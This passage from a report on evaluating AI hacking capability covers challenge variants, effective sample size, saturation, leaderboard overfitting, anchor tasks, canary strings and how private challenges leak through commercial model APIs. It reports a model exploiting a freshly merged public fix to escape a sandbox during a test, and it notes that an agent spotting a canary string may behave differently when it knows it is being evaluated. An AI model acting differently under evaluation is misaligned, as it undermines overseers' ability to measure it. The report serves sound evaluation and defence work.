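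Using an AI agent to check that variants are solvable introduces a bias, because the evaluator keeps only the variants that this agent can solve. A stronger model retried 150 ranges that RangeFactory had rejected and solved 12. The rejected variants may include some of the hardest and most useful ones. A scripted solution avoids this problem, but somebody has to write one that works for every variant.

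A successful solver run can be misleading. For example, the solver may succeed without the planted flaw, so CyberForge also runs each attack on the original program.

The variant may also be solvable without containing what its label promises. Wan (2026), in *VAST*, describes a generator that puts each variant through four checks:

1. Ordinary use works and reveals nothing secret.
2. The reference attack succeeds.
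3. Incomplete attacks fail.
4. A patch stops the reference attack without disrupting ordinary use.

All the variants on record had passed, but Wan later audited the code and withdrew seven of the 88 underlying topics. One was supposed to involve a standard type of login token but only compared pieces of text. If an agent had solved it, the result would have counted as evidence of a skill the agent had not used.

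Finally, the solver may know something that the agent has no reasonable way to discover. In another of Wan's experiments, the attack depended on an internal software module that the server did not advertise, and agents failed in all 18 attempts. When the server listed its installed modules, they succeeded in all 18. A reference solution that already contained the module's name would have solved both versions. A better check for this is to have a person or model attempt at least a sample of the variants with only the agent's instructions.

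Solvable variants can also differ in difficulty. Another picoCTF challenge encrypted a message with a random key from 0 to 255, and one of its 100 instances got the key 0, which left the message unencrypted. That instance would have passed a check by an automatic solver. A second solver that submitted anything in the supplied files that looked like a flag would have caught the problem.

Variants can also differ in difficulty when all of them work, which is harder to catch. Evolve-CTF used the original solutions to confirm that its variants remained solvable, yet the same models succeeded on 97.3% of attempts at the renamed versions and 64.0% at those with all four insertions. If an evaluator tested one model on the renamed versions and an equally capable successor on those with all four insertions, the successor would appear much less capable. It is safer to give both models the same mix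 of variation types and run a few older models on each batch to check whether the difficulty has changed.

### Why 200 variants are not 200 tasks

A model tends to either solve or fail most variants of one template. Its results on the invoicing site, for example, will probably depend mainly on whether it understands missing ownership checks. Twenty versions of the site therefore provide much less information about its general hacking ability than 20 unrelated challenges would.

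Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose there are k templates with m variants each, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. If the results have variance σ², the variance of the average score is:

**σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ km**

For n independent tasks, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

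**Effective sample size = km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)**

With ten templates, 20 variants of each and a correlation of 0.8 between results on variants of the same template, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ 16.2, or about 12. The 200 variants therefore provide only slightly more information than the ten original challenges. If a model solves half of the variants, the standard error of its score is about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the variants as independent would report 3.5 points and might mistake noise for a difference between two models.

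As the number of variants per template grows, the effective sample size approaches k ÷ r, which is 12.5 in this example, so even 1,000 variants per template would add almost nothing. Writing more templates helps much more. If the same 200 variants came from 50 templates, with four variants each, they would be worth about 59 independent tasks.

The correlation between results on variants of the same template depends on what changes between them. If only the flag changes, it should be close to 1, apart from the randomness in a model's own attempts. It should be lower if the flaw moves to a new place. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from trial runs by comparing how much results vary within and between templates. The estimate will be rough with only ten templates, and it may differ between models.

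The formula also assumes that the templates are unrelated to each other, and generated collections can easily violate that assumption. RangeFactory's 1,148 ranges come from 287 attack chains, each placed in four networks of different sizes. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 338 independent tasks. That figure is probably too high, because the 287 chains reuse the same 213 vulnerabilities.

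Wan uses the term "skin-swapping" for cosmetic changes, such as moving a challenge to a different industry, that make a benchmark look more diverse than it is. To avoid this, Wan counts variants, topics and families of flaws separately. VAST has 1,387 variants, but they come from 81 topics and 72 families of flaws, or 62 families if similar attack chains count as one. Evaluators who use variants should also report the number of templates and calculate uncertainty from the differences between templates.

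Correlated variants are useful for measuring the effect of one change. Jiang and colleagues put the same attack chains in every size of network, so differences between the chains largely cancel out, and the comparison is much more precise than it would have been with four unrelated sets of ranges. The best model's success rate fell from 60.8% with about seven visible machines and services to 50.2% with about 50, while its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177.

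## How long a private challenge stays useful

Evaluators need to know why a challenge is no longer useful before they pay to replace it. If its flag has leaked, they can swap in a new variant. But if models have become skilled enough to solve the challenge unaided, an equally difficult variant will be no better than the original.

A private challenge can stop being useful in three main ways. Models may become skilled enough to solve it (saturation). Its text, files or solution may leak (exposure). Developers may also keep adjusting their models and agents in response to their scores, without ever seeing the task, until the scores overstate what the models can do (adaptive overfitting).

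### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but still low, they call it stagnation. To measure how far the top scores have bunched together, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error (SE):

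**R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ SE**

**Saturation index = e^(−R²)**

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model solves 38 of 40 private challenges and the fifth-best solves 33, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is then about 17 points, R is 0.72 and the index is 0.60, which they class as moderate saturation. Even if all 40 tasks counted, the gap would be within the usual 95% margin of about 14 points. A set this small can therefore stop distinguishing the best models well before they solve every challenge.

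Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test data hidden made no clear difference. This evidence is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private, but the result is unsurprising because models can improve enough to solve a task even if it is hidden. Expert-curated benchmarks were less likely to be saturated, although differences in age may explain part of that.

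The remedy for saturation is harder tasks.

### Adaptive overfitting

A developer can overfit to a secret test by luck alone. Suppose it submits ten versions of a model to a set of 40 challenges, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each challenge. The best of the ten will score about 62% on average, even though all ten are equally good. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's skill by about 12 points. Real versions of one model tend to solve the same tasks, so the effect would usually be smaller. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best.

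Repeating the process makes things worse, because each new version builds on choices that earlier scores influenced. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged that competitors might have overfitted to those tasks without seeing them.

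The more detailed the feedback evaluators give, the easier it is to overfit to a test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of "routers", programs that randomly chose which of two models would answer each question. They used the feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. The combined router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. This rose to 95% of trials when the leaderboard also showed results by task for every router that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

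These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than an institute like AISI would accept for a private hacking test. Ordinary use also seems less worrying, since Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. The risk is probably low for a set that a developer's models are tested on a few times a year, and much higher for an internal set that the developer's researchers consult every week while building an agent.

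Evaluators can reduce the risk by reporting less. A total score out of 40 has 41 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4, bits of information. A list of which challenges the model solved can carry up to 40 bits. A method called the Ladder goes further by updating the published score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Evaluators can also keep some challenges in reserve and report no scores on them during development. But a developer who learns only the total can't tell which of the model's skills are cause for concern.

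### Telling the three apart

All three can produce the same rising score. The best way to tell them apart is to write new challenges of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model does equally well on them.

| | Saturation | Exposure | Adaptive overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on fresh challenges | As high as on the old ones | Lower | Lower |
| Where the old score rose | Across the set, usually starting with easier tasks | On the leaked tasks, however hard | A little on many tasks |
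| Which models improved | New models from several developers | Models that could have learned or looked up the leaked material | Models whose developers received repeated scores |
| Transcripts | Exploration, mistakes and a working attack | Sometimes unexplained knowledge of a name, password or flag | Nothing unusual |
| Remedy | Harder challenges | Replace the leaked challenges and close the leak | Fresh challenges and less feedback |

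None of these signs is conclusive on its own. With 40 old and 40 fresh challenges, chance could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points. The fresh challenges might also be harder than their author intended. To check, the evaluator can run an older model that could not have learned the old set. If its score drops as much on the fresh challenges, they are probably harder. If only the new model's score drops, exposure or overfitting is more likely.

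Evaluators should also rule out changes to the test setup as the cause of a higher score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger token budgets raise success rates, so a model may appear to have improved when the evaluator has only let it work for longer. A better scaffold can have the same effect.

### The Last Ones

Within months, AISI's range The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, became much less useful for comparing the best models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range's 32-step attack. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 had come out two months earlier.

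AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the attack too, in three of ten attempts, the same number as that first version of Mythos Preview. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The two best finished it in six and seven of ten attempts, a difference too small to separate them with so few runs. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average.

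This looks like saturation, because models from different developers improved in the same period and also improved on other cyber tests. AISI had published a description of the range, so limited exposure is possible, but an agent would still have to carry out the 32 steps itself.

The range is still useful for testing weaker models. In July, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were well behind the leaders. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 also finished the attack once in ten attempts, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A range can therefore show when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, even after it stops separating the leading models. To separate those, AISI needed harder ranges such as Zero Energy.

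AISI has kept its suite of single challenges useful partly by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to estimate time horizons. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The limit keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but the scores then understate what the models can do, and an attacker would not have to follow the limit.

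### Irregular's suites and the move to real systems

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar pattern on Atomic Challenges, the company's private single tasks. Models scored close to zero on the hard ones until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Scores on the public Cybench set also rose steeply in the second half of 2025. A leak of public solutions could inflate Cybench scores but not scores on private tasks, so the rise in both suggests that models really had improved. Irregular also credits better scaffolds and tools, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

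A year later, Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on all three of its suites.

| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
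| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

A better model could not score higher on two of the three Atomic categories. The third, Evasion, tests whether a model can avoid detection. Its scores barely differ between models but are far from 100%, which looks like what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The models may share a weakness, or some of the tasks may be faulty, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

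In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved all 22 Atomic tasks at least once, two more than Astra, even though Astra had the higher average in every category. Counting tasks solved at least once is therefore a poor way to rank models that solve nearly all of them. Astra also succeeded at least once on nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, so that suite may not stay useful much longer either.

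FrontierCyber leaves models the most room to improve. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges that each combine a real system, a fixed objective and a fixed starting position. For example, a model may start inside an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and have to read one of the user's files. Irregular plants no flaw in the system and has no reference solution. It hides a flag that a model can reach only by achieving the objective, then resets the system so the next model starts from the same position.

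This means an author's imagination no longer limits difficulty, but Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is from factors such as how readable the code is, how closely security researchers have examined it, and how many steps an attack is likely to need. The predictions did not match these two models' results very well. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and adjusts its ratings after seeing how models solve the challenges.

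A challenge built on a real system can also become less useful each time a model solves it. When a model finds an unknown flaw, Irregular reports it to the vendor, because keeping it secret to preserve the test would leave users at risk. Once the vendor fixes the flaw, that attack no longer works on the latest version. Irregular can keep the old version, but later models may have read about the flaw, in which case the challenge tests whether they can exploit a known flaw rather than discover one. By contrast, an author can reuse a planted flaw in an invented program for as long as it stays secret.

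A public fix can expose a private challenge less than an hour before a test. In one challenge, Sol had to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. It searched the software's public code repository and found a fix that the maintainers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out what the fix was for, built an attack on the unpatched version and got the flag five hours after the merge. The maintainers' next release, which contained the fix, came four days later. The result shows a worrying ability to exploit a public fix quickly, but it doesn't show whether Sol could have found the flaw unaided.

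Irregular handles these changes by defining snapshots, which fix the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. A snapshot still becomes easier as people publish information about its flaws, so Irregular compares models only if it tests them on the same snapshot at the same time.

Sol's score rose from 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its first assessment to 34 of 226 (15%) when Irregular compared it with Astra. Changes in the mix of challenges, the tools or public knowledge of the flaws may explain the rise. Astra solved 38% of the later set, about two and a half times Sol's rate on the same challenges. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's earlier one would have made the improvement look almost fourfold.

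### Anchor tasks

Replacing tasks keeps a test useful but makes progress harder to track. If a new model scores higher on a new edition, either the model is better or the edition is easier. Keeping every task would avoid this problem, but the test would gradually saturate or leak.

A common compromise is to keep some tasks unchanged from one edition to the next. These anchor tasks show whether a change in the total score comes from the models or from the other tasks.

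In an invented example, each edition has 40 challenges, and ten of them, the anchors, are the same in every edition. Model A takes the first edition and model B takes the second.

| | Model A, first edition | Model B, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other challenges | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Total | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The totals are equal, but B did better on the challenges that both models attempted. B is therefore probably the stronger model, and the second edition was harder.

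The odds of success give a rough idea of how much harder the new challenges were. A's odds were 6 to 4, or 1.5, on both the anchors and the other challenges, so the two groups were equally hard for A. B's odds were 9 on the anchors but only 1 on the new challenges, a ninefold drop. If B had taken the first edition, it would have been expected to solve about 90% of its challenges, or 36 of 40. If A had taken the second, the same ninefold drop would have made its odds on the new challenges 1.5 ÷ 9, a success rate of about 14%, and it would have solved about 10 of 40 overall.

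This assumes that the challenges in each group are equally hard and that a harder group lowers both models' odds by the same factor. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids the first assumption by estimating a difficulty for each task along with an ability for each model. CAISI uses an approach inspired by it to combine results from several benchmarks. On CAISI's scale, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so B's sixfold advantage on the anchors would be about 310 points.

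Ten anchors are too few for much confidence. If two models each had a 75% chance of solving each anchor, their results would differ by three or more anchors about one time in five. Anchors also need to be moderately difficult, because one that every model solves can't be used to tell which model is better.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of AISI's 96 single challenges so that it can compare new models with old ones. It found that the latest open-weight models performed about as well on these 70 as closed models released four or five months earlier. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, so the subset is better for tracking models behind the leaders than for telling the leaders apart. The choice of comparison models did not change when AISI checked it with all 96 tasks and a larger token budget.

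The biggest danger is that anchors leak, which is more likely the longer they stay in use, and they stay in use longest. A leak would distort the correction as well as the score. If B had learned some of the anchors from leaked solutions, the evaluator would overestimate both B's ability and the difficulty of the second edition.

Instead of keeping the tasks fixed, evaluators can run an older model on each new edition. Irregular did this when it retested Sol alongside Astra. This method is safer when the tasks change, as in FrontierCyber, but it takes more computing and works only while the developer keeps the older model available.

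### Rotation, retirement and canary strings

Rotation means replacing part of a set on a schedule instead of waiting for the set to fail. If an evaluator replaces the oldest ten of 40 challenges in each edition, each challenge lasts for four editions, and neighbouring editions share 30 challenges that could be used to compare scores. At the rough price of £11,000 per challenge implied by AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities, the ten new challenges would cost about £110,000 per edition. Rotation limits the damage from leaks and overfitting, but it helps with saturation only if the new challenges are harder. Comparing distant editions requires a chain of comparisons through the editions in between, and each comparison adds some error.

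Evaluators should remove a leaked challenge from the main score at once, but a saturated one may still be useful. Irregular notes that evaluators can use old suites to compare smaller models, confirm that a model has reached a known level, and detect whether a new version has lost a skill. They can move saturated challenges to a secondary set and exclude them when ranking the best models.

Publishing retired challenges lets outsiders look for faults in them and judge whether past scores were trustworthy. It also gives developers new training material, so a published challenge can never go back into a private set. Before publishing a challenge, the evaluator should check that it reveals nothing about challenges still in use, such as variants with the same flaw. Anchors have to stay private for as long as any later edition depends on them, and a challenge that contains an unpatched flaw in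 real software should stay private until the flaw is fixed. A cautious evaluator can publish just a small sample. For example, Irregular, which normally shares only aggregate results, said it would publish the full workings of one private challenge.

Challenge writers can add a canary string, a long random marker that appears nowhere else, to each file before sharing it. The string usually comes with a request not to train on any document that contains it. AI developers can then search their training data for the string and remove matching files. The "canary" values in FrontierCyber instead show that an agent has reached protected information during a test.

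A canary string keeps a challenge out of training data only if developers filter for it, and only for copies that still contain it. A player's write-up, a screenshot or a paraphrased solution will usually leave it out. The string can also provide evidence of a leak. If a model can complete it given only the first half, the model's training data almost certainly included it. A model that can't complete the string may still have learned the solution from another source.

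If the agent can read the canary string during a test, it may realise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. The challenge's author can avoid this by putting the string only in the source files, notes and reference solution. But then the string does not protect what the agent reads and sends to the model's provider through an API, which is the material most likely to leave the evaluator's control during a test.

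## How private challenges can leak through commercial model APIs

Commercial AI models usually run on computers owned by their developer or a cloud company, and evaluators send them requests through an application programming interface (API). Even if an evaluator stores a challenge on a secure server, every test can therefore send most of it to an outside company. For a closed model, that company is often the developer, which has the most to gain from seeing the challenges in advance.

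### What the provider receives during a run

In the invoicing example, the website, the agent's tools and the scaffold all run on the evaluator's machines, and the model runs on the provider's. The scaffold's first request contains the agent's instructions. The model replies with a command to list the source files, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the list. The model then requests a file, and the scaffold sends its contents. Within a few steps, the provider has the code for the printable copies, including the place where the ownership check is missing. Later the provider also receives the request that fetches the second customer's invoice, and then the invoice, with the flag in the notes.

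The scaffold normally resends the whole conversation with every request, because the model doesn't remember earlier ones. If a run takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the last request contains about 80,000 tokens. A provider that stored only this request would have almost the entire run.

The transcript of a successful run is a worked solution, like the competition write-ups that some developers already use to train hacking agents. A failed run reveals the task and the files the agent opened, but not how to get the flag. Exposure therefore gets worse as models improve, because stronger models leave more complete solutions with the provider.

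The reference solution, the grader and any files the agent never opened stay with the evaluator. Changing the flag for each run gives little protection because the attack stays the same.

Other companies may receive the material too. If an evaluator uses another company's model to read the test transcripts, that company gets the finished solutions. An agent that searches the web may send details of the challenge to a search service. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps web search off partly for this reason. A challenge author can also leak material by pasting broken code from the challenge into a consumer chatbot for help.

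### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow

After answering a request, the provider may discard it or keep it in a short-term log. Automated classifiers may scan it for signs of misuse, and if one flags it, staff may read it and the provider may store it longer. The worst outcome for an evaluator is that the text becomes training data for a later model.

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has promised not to train on API data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar promise in *API and data retention*. Their rules on storing the data are more complicated.

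| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on API data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |
| Ordinary storage | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for most models, at least 30 days for the most capable |
| Flagged content | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for classifier scores |
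| Zero data retention | With approval, for some API functions | With approval, for some API functions, but not for the most capable models by default |
| Main exception to zero retention | OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers | Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to 2 years |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists the longer storage periods for flagged content, as well as a five-year period for anything a customer submits as feedback. A tester who reports a bug during a private challenge could therefore cause the transcript to be stored for five years instead of a month.

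Zero data retention with OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't cover uploaded files or batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests to be answered later. OpenAI also excludes its API endpoint for running evaluations. Anthropic's hosted code execution keeps data for up to 30 days, whereas its bash tool runs commands on the customer's own machines and leaves nothing extra with Anthropic. Hacking evaluators normally run the agent's tools themselves, so they can avoid most of these gaps. But Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block functions that zero data retention doesn't cover, so one wrong setting in a scaffold could cause a challenge to be stored without producing an error.

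Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of data storage for its strongest models. The company says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Covered Models* lists six of these models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, such as after a flag, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter.

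Anthropic puts a model on the list when its abilities, for example in cybersecurity, are much stronger than those of earlier models. Zero retention is therefore hardest to get for the models that evaluators most need to test with private hacking challenges.

Both companies have since developed ways to look for misuse without holding the customer's text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity the systems detected but don't see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement that sends any flags to the customer. This would suit an evaluator, whose staff could confirm that an apparent attack was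 a test.

OpenAI can still deny a particular customer zero retention on a model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. This could plausibly happen to an account that attacks simulated networks all day, unless OpenAI knows who is using it and why.

It is less clear whether a provider could use a hacking transcript to train a safety classifier. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes Anthropic's promise not to use the stored data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose". That wording does not rule out safety-related training. Anthropic's API terms prohibit "model training" without permission, which might include training classifiers, since they are also models.

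Training a classifier on a transcript would create more copies of the solution inside the company, though it would not teach Claude how to solve the challenge. The classifier might also learn to block that particular challenge, and a later model could then score worse on it for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Why providers are likely to flag hacking tests

A good hacking test looks like an attack, so misuse classifiers should flag it. Anthropic's new monitoring looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. An agent working through the invoicing range would produce both, because it has to exploit a website and then use a login it finds in someone else's invoice.

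Refusal rates give some idea of how much more attention hacking tasks attract than other tasks. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing firm Vals AI let older Claude models step in whenever Fable 5.1 refused. They stepped in on 195 of the 262 reverse-engineering tasks in SRE-Bench (74%), compared with 23 of the 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (9%), a general test of command-line work. Vals AI had reported in June that the original Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, The Batch.

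A refusal may not count as the kind of policy violation that lets Anthropic keep text for two years, so an evaluator can't use these figures to work out how much of a test the company would store. But the figures make it unsafe to assume that Anthropic would handle a private hacking challenge as described for ordinary traffic.

Government testers at AISI have run cyber tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, in configurations that ordinary customers can't buy. This keeps the classifiers from blocking the agent, but the developer may still log the agent's requests. Anthropic's terms let customers agree on different storage rules with the company, so for a sensitive pre-release assessment, the private agreement matters more than the published terms.

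### Evidence of exposure

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) gives the largest count of benchmark material sent to commercial models, covering ChatGPT's first year. It reviewed 255 papers, 212 of which had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a relevant way. In 90 of those 212 (about 42%), the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. This exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets.

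The total is an estimate. If a paper didn't give the number of items and its authors didn't reply when asked, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that it had used the whole dataset, which could make the total too high. Balloccu and colleagues also counted only the largest exposure when several papers used the same dataset, which could make the total too low. They called data "leaked" if OpenAI was free to train on it, whether or not it did.

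The study left out papers that had used only the API, because OpenAI's terms excluded API data from training. It is therefore better evidence of how people use models than of whether providers keep their promises. Some researchers were still using the web interface in September 2023, six months after the API became available, often because it was free. None of the papers indicated that the researchers had opted out of training. Even an evaluator with an excellent API contract can leak a challenge the same way if one employee tries it in a consumer chatbot.

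Balloccu and colleagues also cite a finding that, after an update, ChatGPT did better on benchmarks it had already been exposed to. That is consistent with training on user data, but the update could also have made the model better in general.

The ARC-AGI tests are a more recent example, and a closer one because they use hidden tasks. Each task is a visual puzzle in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2. The organisers send the "semi-private" set to commercial APIs and accept that this carries "some risk of leakage". They keep the other set fully private and use it for final scoring in their competition.

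ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, but it still expects that some tasks may leak over time, so it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. In June 2026, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the 30-day storage rule. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* included a score of 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic had meanwhile begun offering some customers temporary zero retention for its Fable models, which may explain the change.

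ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models can learn the public tasks from the internet, so they should score higher on them. If scores on the semi-private tasks catch up, those tasks may have leaked. But scores also converge when models approach 100% on both sets, so the comparison is most useful while a benchmark is still hard. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves little room for a gap.

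The fully private set is safer, but if the organisers had refused to expose any hidden tasks, they would have had a much poorer idea of what the best systems could do. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on the fully private set. In the same year, the organisers verified a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which they could test only by sending tasks to an outside company.

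Neither case involves a hacking challenge, and neither proves that a provider trained on tasks after promising not to. That would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data and, as Balloccu and colleagues point out, some models have filters that stop them from reproducing it.

Evaluators can at least make a leak traceable, as picoCTF's organisers did with their flags. For example, an evaluator could give the backup server in the invoicing range a different name for each provider. If a later model guessed one of those names before it had seen the network, the evaluator would know which provider's copy had leaked. This would detect a leak only if the model had memorised the challenge in detail.

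### How small risks add up

A private challenge has to stay secret through every assessment, so even a low risk per assessment becomes important. If the assessments are independent and each has a probability p of exposing the challenge, the probability of at least one exposure in n assessments is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each assessment had a 1% risk of a leak, a figure invented for illustration, the probability of at least one leak after 50 assessments would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It would pass 50% at the 69th assessment. Halving the risk to 0.5% would reduce the probability after 50 assessments to about 22%.

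Nobody knows the value of p, and it surely differs between providers. A few risky assessments can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that 45 of the 50 assessments have a risk of 0.1% each, because the evaluator has good agreements with those providers, and that the other five go through a service it knows little about, with a risk of 5% each. The probability of at least one exposure is 1 − (0.999⁴⁵ × 0.95⁵), or about 26%. Without those five assessments, it would be about 4%. Refusing to send a challenge through a doubtful service would therefore reduce the risk far more than negotiating slightly better terms with the other providers.

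The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If the danger is a lasting fault in how a provider handles its logs, ten tests with that provider share a single risk. If each of five providers has a 1% chance of such a fault, the probability of any exposure is about 5%, however many tests the evaluator runs. But a provider with the fault could expose every challenge the evaluator had sent it.

Exposure also doesn't always spoil a test. A transcript may be deleted from a log after 30 days without anyone reading it. If only one exposure in ten led to a model learning the solution, the 1% risk per assessment would fall to 0.1%, and the probability of a spoiled test after 50 assessments would be about 5%. Evaluators can't observe whether an exposure leads to learning, so a cautious evaluator would use the 1% risk.

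### Contracts and zero retention

The cheapest defence is a contract that forbids training, limits storage and names the people who may read the data. It works for closed models and doesn't require new technology. But the evaluator has to trust the provider's account of what happens to the data, and a contract can't prevent a mistake or a break-in.

Deliberate cheating by a large developer seems less likely than an accident. Businesses send these companies source code and confidential plans worth far more than a set of hacking puzzles, and they would all be alarmed if a developer were shown to have broken its promise not to train on their data. A small developer that has few business customers and badly wants to do well on a famous test has more incentive to cheat.

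Zero retention helps prevent later leaks, because text that a provider never stored can't be stolen or end up in a training set by mistake. It doesn't protect the text while the provider is processing the request, and the provider may still store flagged content. Even under zero retention, Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results, although these should reveal much less than a transcript.

Evaluators can strengthen both defences by sending fewer challenges in each assessment. If each assessment used a random half of the set, each challenge would be sent in about 25 of 50 assessments. At the same 1% risk per assessment, its chance of exposure would fall from 39% to 22%. Scores would be noisier, though, because each model would attempt fewer tasks.

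### Confidential computing

An evaluator could rely less on trust if neither it nor the model's provider could see the other's secrets. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *TRUCE*, calling it "private benchmarking", and built a working system. One of their approaches uses confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

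In outline, a test of this kind would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run inside the protected area.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks.
4. The program runs the test inside the protected area and releases only the agreed results.

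The developer never sees the tasks, and the evaluator never gets the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Rajore and colleagues report that this protection adds negligible overhead. They also tried cryptographic methods, which let two parties compute a result from data they keep hidden from each other. These methods require less trust in the hardware but add more overhead, which the researchers describe only as "tractable".

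Hacking tests are harder to protect in this way than a list of questions. An agent may exchange hundreds of messages with its target, so the vulnerable machines would have to be inside the protected area or have an encrypted connection to it. Evaluators also need to read the transcripts to check for cheating, so the system would have to release them to evaluators but not to the developer. A developer also may not want to run a highly capable hacking model where it can't monitor what the model does.

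Both sides would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and check the program carefully, since it could secretly copy the tasks out. Most importantly, the developer has to cooperate, because an evaluator can't impose confidential computing on a company that offers only an ordinary API.

### Open weights and the Kimi K3 assessment

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so the tasks never reach the developer's servers or leave the evaluator's control. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights. When it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, it didn't use the two open-weight developers' own services, which kept its tasks away from them. An evaluator that rents a model from another hosting company still has to trust that company.

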